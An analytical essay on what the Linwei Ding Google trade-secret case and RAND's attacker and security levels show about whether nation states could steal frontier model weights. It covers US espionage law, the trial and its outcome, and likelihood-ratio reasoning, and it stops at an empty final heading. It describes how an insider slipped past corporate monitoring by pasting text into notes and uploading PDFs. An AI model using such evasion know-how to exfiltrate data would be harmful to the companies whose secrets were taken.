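# What insider document theft shows about nation-state theft of frontier model weights

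## What can be stolen from an AI company, and who might steal it

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the finished models as computer files. They also hold the know-how, code and hardware designs used to make the models. Employees of AI companies have already copied and taken confidential documents, and people who worry about AI security often cite these cases as evidence that a foreign government could steal a frontier model. The strength of that evidence depends on what the employees took and how an employee compares with an intelligence service.

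### Weights, insights, documents and code

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts from a fixed structure, called the architecture, and adjusts the numbers inside it until the model's outputs are good enough to use. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of the weights of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, can run that model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that a model's weights are valuable because they are the product of expensive computing power, training data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief with the weights avoids these expenses and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from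 the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that its maker applies.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts them by the stage at which developers use them. Some, such as the transformer architecture behind most of today's language models, improve the training itself. Others improve a model after its main training, and a third group makes a finished model run faster or answer better.

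Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one example. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A rival that learned this before researchers published it would have gained no model to run, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes another technique that fits in a sentence: letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. This brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

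According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For a recipient who has those, some insights may be worth more than any single model, because they also help to build the next one. Stealing the weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

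Ordinary design documents and source code do not contain a trained model. A design document describes how to build or operate something. The chip blueprints in the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, are an example. Some of them were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Source code is the text of a program, such as the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips.

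Documents and code can still carry insights. A training recipe may exist at once as code, as an internal write-up and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and a thief can get it from any of the three. So "confidential AI documents" might include chip drawings, a method that would save a competitor a year, or meeting notes of no use to anyone outside the company.

### Four kinds of thief

CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider threat as the potential for someone to harm an organisation through authorised access to it or special understanding of it. This covers carelessness as well as malice. For theft, a narrower definition is more useful, in which an insider is someone whose job gives them legitimate access to what they take. An engineer who is allowed to open a file can still steal it by sending it to a competitor.

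The simplest case is an employee who acts alone, without outside direction, and takes what they can already access. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* lists typical motives, including personal gain, resentment over a missed promotion or bonus, and the hope that stolen data will help a career elsewhere.

A recruited insider has the same access as any other insider but works for an outside party, having been paid, persuaded, coerced or placed in the job. CISA calls this a collusive threat and notes that the recruiters are frequently cybercriminals. RAND lists bribery, extortion and "candidate placement" (getting one's own agent hired) among the ways to reach model weights, and the 2026 report adds seduction.

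Criminal groups usually work from outside and for money. In 2022, for example, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. A state service is an intelligence or military organisation that steals on a government's orders, by hacking, through people or both. The four kinds of thief overlap because a criminal group or a state service can recruit an insider. To classify a theft, an investigator therefore has to find out who ordered it as well as who copied the file.

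### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five grades, OC1 to OC5, by operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the scale unchanged. The figures for each grade are upper bounds, so an operation belongs to a grade if it is roughly as capable as the team described, or less capable.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
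|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
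| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking, human intelligence and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

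The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. These budgets probably understate the gap between a state and everyone else, because they cover only the specific operation. A state service that has already paid for its hacking tools and network of agents can reuse them at little extra cost.

OC4 operations are also routine. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of them a year, while OC5 is for the handful of operations that a government cares about most. By one published count, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A government that wants a frontier model could therefore mount either grade of operation, depending on how badly it wants the model.

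OC3 groups an insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, with a team of ten professional hackers, although the two have little in common. The researcher has much less money and technical skill but already has access to sensitive material. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures overlap only in part. The grouping therefore reflects the cost of defence and does not mean that either attacker can do what the other can.

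This conflicts somewhat with another of RAND's rules, that each grade includes all the capacities of the grades below it. Under that rule, an OC4 state service can do whatever an insider can, but in practice an outside service first has to get an insider's access, by breaking in or recruiting someone, and it may fail.

### The matching security levels

Each grade of attacker has a matching grade of defence, from SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system, for example, can likely stop OC3 attackers. The claims are weaker for the top two grades. An SL4 system should stop "most" standard operations by leading states, and an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of their top-priority operations.

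RAND lists minimum security measures for each level, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. At SL2, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. SL3 adds an insider threat programme and software that lets staff work with the weights but makes them hard to copy. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At SL5, all weights except those in production use are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so. The threat model doesn't include insiders until SL3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company that stops at SL2.

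The 2026 report applies the same five security levels to algorithmic insights but lists separate measures for protecting them. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights, so a single security level for the whole company can be misleading.

Both scales rest on expert judgement rather than experiments. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and only two were specialists in insider threats. The team listed 38 methods of attack and looked for a real case of each. A real case showed that a method existed and was not infeasible for that class of attacker. The feasibility scores were a rough average of the experts' opinions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly combined yes-or-no ratings from 20 experts into a five-point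 scale.

RAND had a decent reason to rely on expert judgment instead of a count of known break-ins. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count would make states look weaker than they are. But outsiders cannot check the experts' answers against a record. The experts also agreed least about the strongest attackers, so the scale is least reliable for questions about state theft. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were divided on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

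### Two offences in US law

American prosecutors have two main charges for this kind of theft, both from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both concern trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition is broad enough to cover a file of weights, a chip blueprint or an unpublished training method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the Justice Department has argued that memorising a secret can count as taking it, although the Act does not stop people from using skills they developed lawfully at work.

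To convict someone of trade secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took or copied the secret, meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for juries in western federal courts, lists these elements. The maximum sentence is ten years per count.

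Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years in prison. It differs from ordinary trade secret theft mainly in that the defendant must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. The Congressional Research Service lists other differences, for instance that prosecutors need not prove an intent to injure the owner or any link to commerce. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a foreign company qualifies only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or otherwise dominates it. The benefit can be strategic or tactical as well as financial.

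When Ding argued that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the economic espionage statute does not require this, Courthouse News reported. An employee who acts alone, hoping that a foreign ministry will profit, can therefore commit economic espionage, while an insider bribed by a criminal gang may be guilty only of theft. Prosecutors must still prove what the defendant intended or knew. In August 2026 Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions for lack of that proof, but left his seven convictions for theft of trade secrets in place.

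## The argument from employee theft to state theft

People who cite Linwei Ding's theft from Google as a warning about frontier models rely on an argument with several steps. In full it goes like this:

1. An employee took valuable AI secrets from a company.
2. That company was among the better defended in the industry.
3. A state service is more capable than an employee.
4. The company guards its model weights no better than it guarded the secrets that the employee took.
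5. Therefore a state service could take the weights.

Writers usually give the first three steps and go straight to the conclusion. They seldom state the assumption that the company guards its weights no better than the secrets it lost, but the conclusion depends on it. If the weights are better guarded, the theft of those secrets does not show that anyone could steal the weights.

The argument also assumes that a state would want the weights enough to try to steal them. An interest in chip designs doesn't establish that. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A state might still want the model for its own purposes, such as speeding up its AI research.

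The argument extends to smaller AI companies through the claim that Google was well defended. If Google still lost its secrets, smaller companies could presumably lose theirs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) ranks the companies similarly in describing an imagined theft of weights, with Google, Microsoft and Meta generally having stronger security than OpenAI and Anthropic. But a ranking of whole companies may not hold for every kind of file. A company could protect its customers' email well and still let most of its engineers read design documents.

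### When a weaker thief's success carries over

The argument that a stronger thief can steal what a weaker one stole is valid only when the target, the route and the starting access are the same. The two thieves then differ only in ability, and extra ability cannot make the theft harder.

If a teenager can climb through an unlocked window and take a laptop, a professional burglar could have done the same. It doesn't follow that the burglar could open the safe in the next room, which is a different target, or get in by a different route if the window were locked. And if the teenager lived in the house, we learn very little about burglars from the theft.

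Ding copied text into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, using access that Google had given him. A state service that recruited another engineer in the same position could have obtained the same documents in the same way. But model weights are a different target, and stealing them would probably require a different route, because a file of several terabytes is too large to paste into a notes app. A service without an insider would also lack the access that Ding started with.

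Recruitment matters to the argument because, in the theft that Wasil and colleagues imagine, a company insider probably helps the foreign state get in. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, Dean (2025) assumes that in 2024 about 1,000 people at the leading US company had broad access to its algorithmic insights, and that about five of them were leaking to China, as spies or under coercion. He based this 0.5% rate roughly on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, so it is a guess by analogy.

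The court that cleared Ding of economic espionage called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This helps the argument in one way, because more people could carry out a theft that took so little skill. It also makes the link to a state harder to establish. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government.

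### Three claims of increasing strength

The thefts can support at least three claims, and people who discuss the thefts often shift from one claim to another. The weakest is that someone wants AI secrets. A stronger claim is that AI companies have poor security. The strongest is that a state could steal model weights.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, mainly makes the weakest claim. In FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), published three days after the jury convicted Ding, Jack Burnham treats the case as part of Beijing's continuing effort to steal American technology and connects it to China's shortage of advanced chips. He wants more prosecutions and stricter enforcement of export controls, and does not mention model weights.

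When Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, the judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. The evidence "merely suggested" that Ding came to want to make money from what he took, the judge wrote in a passage reproduced in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The ruling undercuts Burnham's claim that Ding stole on behalf of the Chinese government, which an FBI official quoted by the Justice Department after the verdict also made.

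The case shows that one engineer thought Google's designs would be worth money in China. It is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state wants, and it adds little to the plentiful evidence that already exists on that question. In GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google’s trade secrets*, Bill Hannas, a former CIA expert now at Georgetown University, put the number of known cases of outright theft that benefited China in the hundreds.

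The best-known text arguing that company security is poor is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He calls the Google theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg". In a footnote, he uses it to show how easily an employee could evade security even at Google, which he thinks likely has the best security of any AI lab. In his view, Ding got caught only because he did other careless things, such as promptly starting companies in China.

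FDD gives Google more credit. Google's network logging and physical security did not prevent the theft, but its records gave investigators enough evidence to bring charges. That might be a tolerable result for documents, since the threat of prison deters some people. It would be much less comforting for weights, because an American court can punish the thief but can't get the model back once a foreign state has a copy.

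Aschenbrenner also makes the strongest claim, that states could take the weights, but he bases it on a long list of earlier state operations rather than on the Ding case. One of these was the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He notes that Google DeepMind rated its own protection of weights at level 0, on a scale where level 4 offers some chance of protection against the most capable states. He also reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that, if China made the theft its top priority, it could probably steal the weights of a future human-level AI even after a private crash programme to protect them.

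He also distinguishes weights from algorithmic insights. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would do little for China, and that stealing weights would become really damaging once AI could do AI research. He wanted companies to protect their insights immediately because they were already developing those that later systems would need.

Dean reaches the strongest claim without mentioning the Google theft. He adapts RAND's security levels, defining each as a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing a company's weights within two months. In December 2024 he placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, largely because around 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. He thought Google might be at level 3, but neither level 2 nor level 3 is meant to stop a state.

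Dean also cites a poll from an AI security workshop held in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, and they were making a forecast, not reporting anything they had seen. But a majority that large among people who work on the problem still deserves some weight.

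Talks to AI security audiences make the same case by pointing to what states have already done and the resources they have. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* starts with the F-35 fighter, whose designs China obtained although the US had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property. The speaker in *The AI Security Landscape* cites people from the intelligence community who said that China directly employs more than 100,000 attackers. Neither figure concerns employees who steal for themselves, and most of the published argument that states can steal weights does not depend on insider cases.

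### Doubts about the step to weights

Some writers accept that AI companies leak secrets but doubt that this tells us much about weights. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, states this view most fully in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He argues against the belief that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states at an acceptable cost, and doesn't discuss Ding.

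Brundage concedes that attackers need to succeed only once, that employees may be spies, and that companies that slow their research for security risk losing to competitors. He also says that companies' security measures at the time would not stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. He suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two.

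But Brundage thinks weights are a much better thing to protect. A model with a trillion of them takes up a few terabytes, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the building. Almost nobody needs direct access to the file, and even most of the company's own researchers can send the model questions without holding a copy. He compares weights to the private keys that secure online commerce. Billions of people depend on those keys every day, and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

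Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early post on the same idea, contrasts model weights, which are very large, with emails and source code, which are small enough to be sent out unnoticed. If a data centre could send out only a limited amount of data, an attacker who had taken over its computers might still be unable to send the model out. The author, who disclaims any expertise in security, gave upload limits about a 25% chance of working cheaply as a near-guarantee against everything except physical theft, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

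Both texts are mostly about what companies could build. They give good reason not to assume that weights must be as easy to take as documents, but they don't show that any particular company has made its weights hard to take. Someone could agree with Brundage and still think that a state could steal a frontier model tomorrow, but they would need a better reason than the Ding case.

### How much one theft should change a belief

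A case can be consistent with a claim and still be poor evidence for it. The usual way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio. Here, that means asking how probable a theft like Ding's would be if a company protected its weights poorly, and dividing by how probable it would be if the company protected them well:

likelihood ratio = P(theft of documents, if weights are poorly protected) ÷ P(theft of documents, if weights are well protected)

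The odds after hearing of the theft are the odds before multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the theft is no evidence either way.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company with poorly protected weights has a 0.9 probability of suffering a document theft over some period, and a company with well-protected weights has a 0.7 probability. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's weights were poorly protected would, after learning of a document theft there, move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.29 to 1, or about 56%. Someone who started at 20% would move to about 24%.

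The disagreement is over the second probability. If Brundage is right that secrets leak easily even from a company that secures its weights, 0.7 is reasonable and the theft is weak evidence. Someone who thinks that a company careless with its documents is nearly always careless with its weights might choose 0.3 instead. The ratio is then 3, which raises a 50% belief to 75%. The choice of probability reflects how strongly someone accepts the argument's unstated fourth step.

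Evidence is strong when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, even if it is unlikely under both. Suppose the chance of an employee stealing the weights themselves is 10% at a company that protects them poorly and 1% at one that protects them well. The theft would be ten times as likely under poor protection, so learning of it would raise a 50% belief that the company protects its weights poorly to 91%.

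Four thefts with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 each would raise a 50% belief to about 73%, but only if each was independent evidence about the weights. If the thefts all happened because engineers can easily copy documents at almost any technology company, the other three add little evidence beyond the first.

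## The Linwei Ding case and other thefts by employees

Ding's theft is the best documented of its kind, because prosecutors showed a jury Google's computer logs and his private messages, and had the company's security staff testify. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, published the fullest account of the trial. Most of the dates come from the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) and *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which added charges.

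### Notes and uploads

Ding moved from China to California at 23, earned a master's degree and worked for the chip companies Marvell and Cadence. Google hired him as a software engineer in May 2019. He wrote software that helped GPUs, the chips that do much of the world's AI computing, run efficiently in Google's data centres. Google let him read confidential material for this work, covering the machines, the software that managed them and the AI models that ran on them.

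From his first day, Ding took notes in the Notes app on his work laptop. One summarised a self-help book, but many held text and screenshots copied from Moma, Google's internal website. His lawyers told the jury that these were personal notes to help him remember his work. The habit may well have started that way, since he was taking notes more than a year before he began talking to a recruiter.

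That was in August 2020. By early 2022 the recruiter, who worked in China, had put Ding in touch with six companies there, with little result. Meituan thought he lacked experience in GPU research and development. Another company worried that people accustomed to Google's in-house systems might not adapt well elsewhere. In May 2022 Ding spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that needed a chief technology officer.

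On 21 May 2022 Ding turned 129 of his notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive folder. He converted and uploaded more notes in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. These included 55 of the 105 documents that prosecutors later charged as trade secrets. By the end of July Ding did not yet have a company of his own. Rongshu had offered him the job in June, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and shares.

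In August Yuan asked whether Ding knew Moma and would tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was only partly right, given the Justice Department's view of memorised secrets.

Ding went on uploading files until 2 May 2023, though the charges cover only the period from June 2022 to mid-April 2023.

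### Two start-ups

From late October 2022 to late March 2023 Ding was in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. OpenAI released ChatGPT during his stay, and he and Yuan drew up a plan to buy a large number of AI chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. In April they pitched the idea to IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures. None of them invested. Sinovation needed more detail on how the system would work to judge whether the idea was feasible.

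Prosecutors stressed to the jury that when investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more of Google's documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The dates fit this account. But prosecutors had no evidence that he opened the notes after uploading them, so they had to infer what he wanted them for.

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, on behalf of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he incorporated in October. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, software that divides the work of training one large model among thousands of chips.

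According to prosecutors, Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. He sent the incubator a demonstration video in which he explained technology that Google had built. He listed a Google vice president who had never met him as a reference, with a Gmail address that Ding had set up himself. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address to arrange a phone call, the reply was friendly, and Ding downloaded a voice changer the next day. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

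That autumn he looked for customers and partners. He met with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and officials at a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker. On 20 November he signed an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of Zhisuan, and four days later he presented the company to investors in Beijing. A Zhisuan document from that week described the company's plan for Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In early December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

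### How Google found out

Google noticed Ding's activity twice but did not stop him the first time. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded 66 files from his work computer to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him.

An investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in China, and Fuller noticed that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be at the office. Ding said he had no other job and no plans to leave, and that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He also signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Fuller closed the case without discovering the far larger set of files in the other account.

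Google had the data to work out where Ding was. He had given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding's laptop was connecting from China. In the indictment, prosecutors described an "Impossible Location Signal" meant to alert Google's security team to such mismatches, but The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag this one.

Ding then kept his access for another three weeks. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after signing the statement. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Two days later he tried to open a batch of internal documents, including some that he had no permission to see.

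Around 29 December someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour, searched his past activity and found the uploads. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. Google collected the laptop on 4 January 2024 and went to the FBI on the 5th. Agents searched his home on the 6th, one day before his flight.

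By then more than 19 months had passed since the first upload. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft, since Google's own monitoring caught the 66 files and missed more than 1,200 others. Aschenbrenner was right that Ding's carelessness gave him away, but without the tip Ding would probably have been in Beijing with the files before anyone looked.

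Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, told the jury that the failure happened partly because Ding's copying and pasting had removed details, such as the author's identity and the original folder, that the monitoring software used to recognise confidential documents. Google was also recording about six million uploads and downloads a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific".

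### What the files covered

The trade secrets described the machines that train and run Google's AI models. Prosecutors sorted them into seven categories:

- internal specifications for the main components of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that the company designs itself
- the design and performance of TPU chips, and of the machines and larger systems built around them
- software that manages TPUs and divides work among them
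- the design and performance of Google's GPU machines, which use chips bought from another company
- software that connects GPUs and divides work among them
- a chip on Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines
- software for the SmartNIC

The original indictment had only four counts. Two concerned the designs of TPU versions 4 and 6, one GPUs, and one the cluster management system, which prosecutors called the "brain" of Google's supercomputing data centres.

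None of the categories includes model weights, and neither indictment accuses Ding of taking any. Prosecutors did not charge most of the documents as trade secrets and have published little about what those documents contained. But Ding took them using a notes app, which could not have held a large model's weights.

News reports and court papers give different figures for the size of the theft, mostly because they count different things or count the same files at different stages of the case.

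| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first personal account, as charged in March 2024 | Justice Department |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the same account, as charged in February 2025 | Justice Department |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors said at trial he had transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* |
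| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors charged as trade secrets | Bloomberg Government |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | The Wire China |
| 66 files | The separate upload to a second account in December 2023 | The Wire China |

Ding took 1,255 documents, and prosecutors charged 105 of them, or about one in twelve, as trade secrets. The figures of 500 and 1,000 were minimums, so both are consistent with 1,255. After the verdict, the Justice Department wrote of "more than two thousand pages", which fits the 2,425 pages of alleged trade secrets and leaves out the other documents. Some reports mistakenly give the number of documents, rather than pages, as in the thousands.

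### The dispute over value

Prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor to help show that the technology was secret and extremely valuable. Their experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars.

Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, reviewed the 105 documents and disagreed. He found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. He also told the jury the documents would be worth very little to competitors, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, an index of its reports on the case.

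Both sides could be partly right. An engineer who knows which designs worked at Google can avoid years of dead ends but still be unable to build the system, because that also takes money, chips and a large team. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer. The documents would presumably have been worth more to a large Chinese chip company or a state laboratory than to Ding.

The guilty verdict doesn't settle this question, because a document can be a trade secret even if it doesn't contain enough information to copy a product. The jury could have believed Novak about replication and still convicted Ding.

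The defence also argued that Google had not really kept the documents secret. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said that some documents carried no confidentiality notice, that some of the information had already appeared in patents, and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. Prosecutors had claimed in the indictment that only employees whose work related to the subject could see the trade secrets. That is hard to reconcile with access for 160,000 people, although the defence said "many" of the documents, not all.

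The jury evidently thought that Google had taken reasonable steps, as the law requires. But the defence's figure matters for the argument about weights, because a company that lets 160,000 people read a document has decided that their convenience is worth the risk of a leak. Ding's case would be much better evidence that a thief could get the weights if he had taken chip designs that Google kept under its tightest controls.

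The documents also probably never reached anyone else. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them, and his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Google kept its originals, and nobody has shown that a competitor or a government has a copy, although The Next Web wrote that the material is "still gone". The video that Ding sent to MiraclePlus is the clearest sign that anything got out, if prosecutors were right about its contents. He may also have told colleagues in China what he remembered, which would be much harder to trace.

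### Conviction, acquittal and sentence

The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation. He had faced one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret.

Before the trial, Ding argued that economic espionage requires the thief to disclose the secrets, which he had never done. Judge Chhabria rejected this argument, Courthouse News reported, so the espionage charges depended on what Ding intended or knew when he took the files.

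In an order of 29 June, Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions and refused a new trial. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left for later the question of whether Ding also intended to benefit the Chinese government.

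Ding uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June, Chhabria told prosecutors it was "very hard" to conclude from what Ding did in September or October that he had this intent in April.

Prosecutors answered that Ding could have planned as early as May 2022 to work with the state and carried out the plan later. In December 2023, when he was already courting state-owned customers, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and prosecutors also argued that this download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April. He also thought prosecutors had not told the jury that the December download was itself a theft of trade secrets. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

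On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The problems with the case went beyond the December download and how prosecutors had presented their evidence. Chhabria also considered the later period and, in the passage that MLex reproduced, found only signs that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". A charge based on the December download might therefore have failed too.

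After the acquittal, anyone who cites Ding's case as an example of state theft needs other evidence of a link to the Chinese government. The acquittal doesn't prove that the government had no interest in his files or would have refused them.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Each count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reported two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500. Business Today (2026) gave the same details except for the fine, which it reported as $25,000. One of them probably added or dropped a zero by mistake. Miller's figure is safer to use because it comes from a specialist legal news service that followed the case closely and published its report on the evening of the sentencing.

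Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published on 19 October 2026. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict. When the ruling came out, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal.

That same day the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its investment funds and a partnership owned by one of the funds. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt. The department imposed them under a January 2023 law that covers foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade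 secrets.

China Money Network still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage two months after the acquittal. Hess (2026) wrote in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that he had stolen the technology "apparently to benefit Chinese firms", which is closer to the court's findings. The five targets are a start-up and its investors, and none is a government body. MiraclePlus is a slightly odd target, because prosecutors had presented it at trial as one of the parties Ding deceived. The State Department does not have to prove its case to a jury, so the sanctions add little evidence about who was meant to benefit.

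### Other thefts by employees

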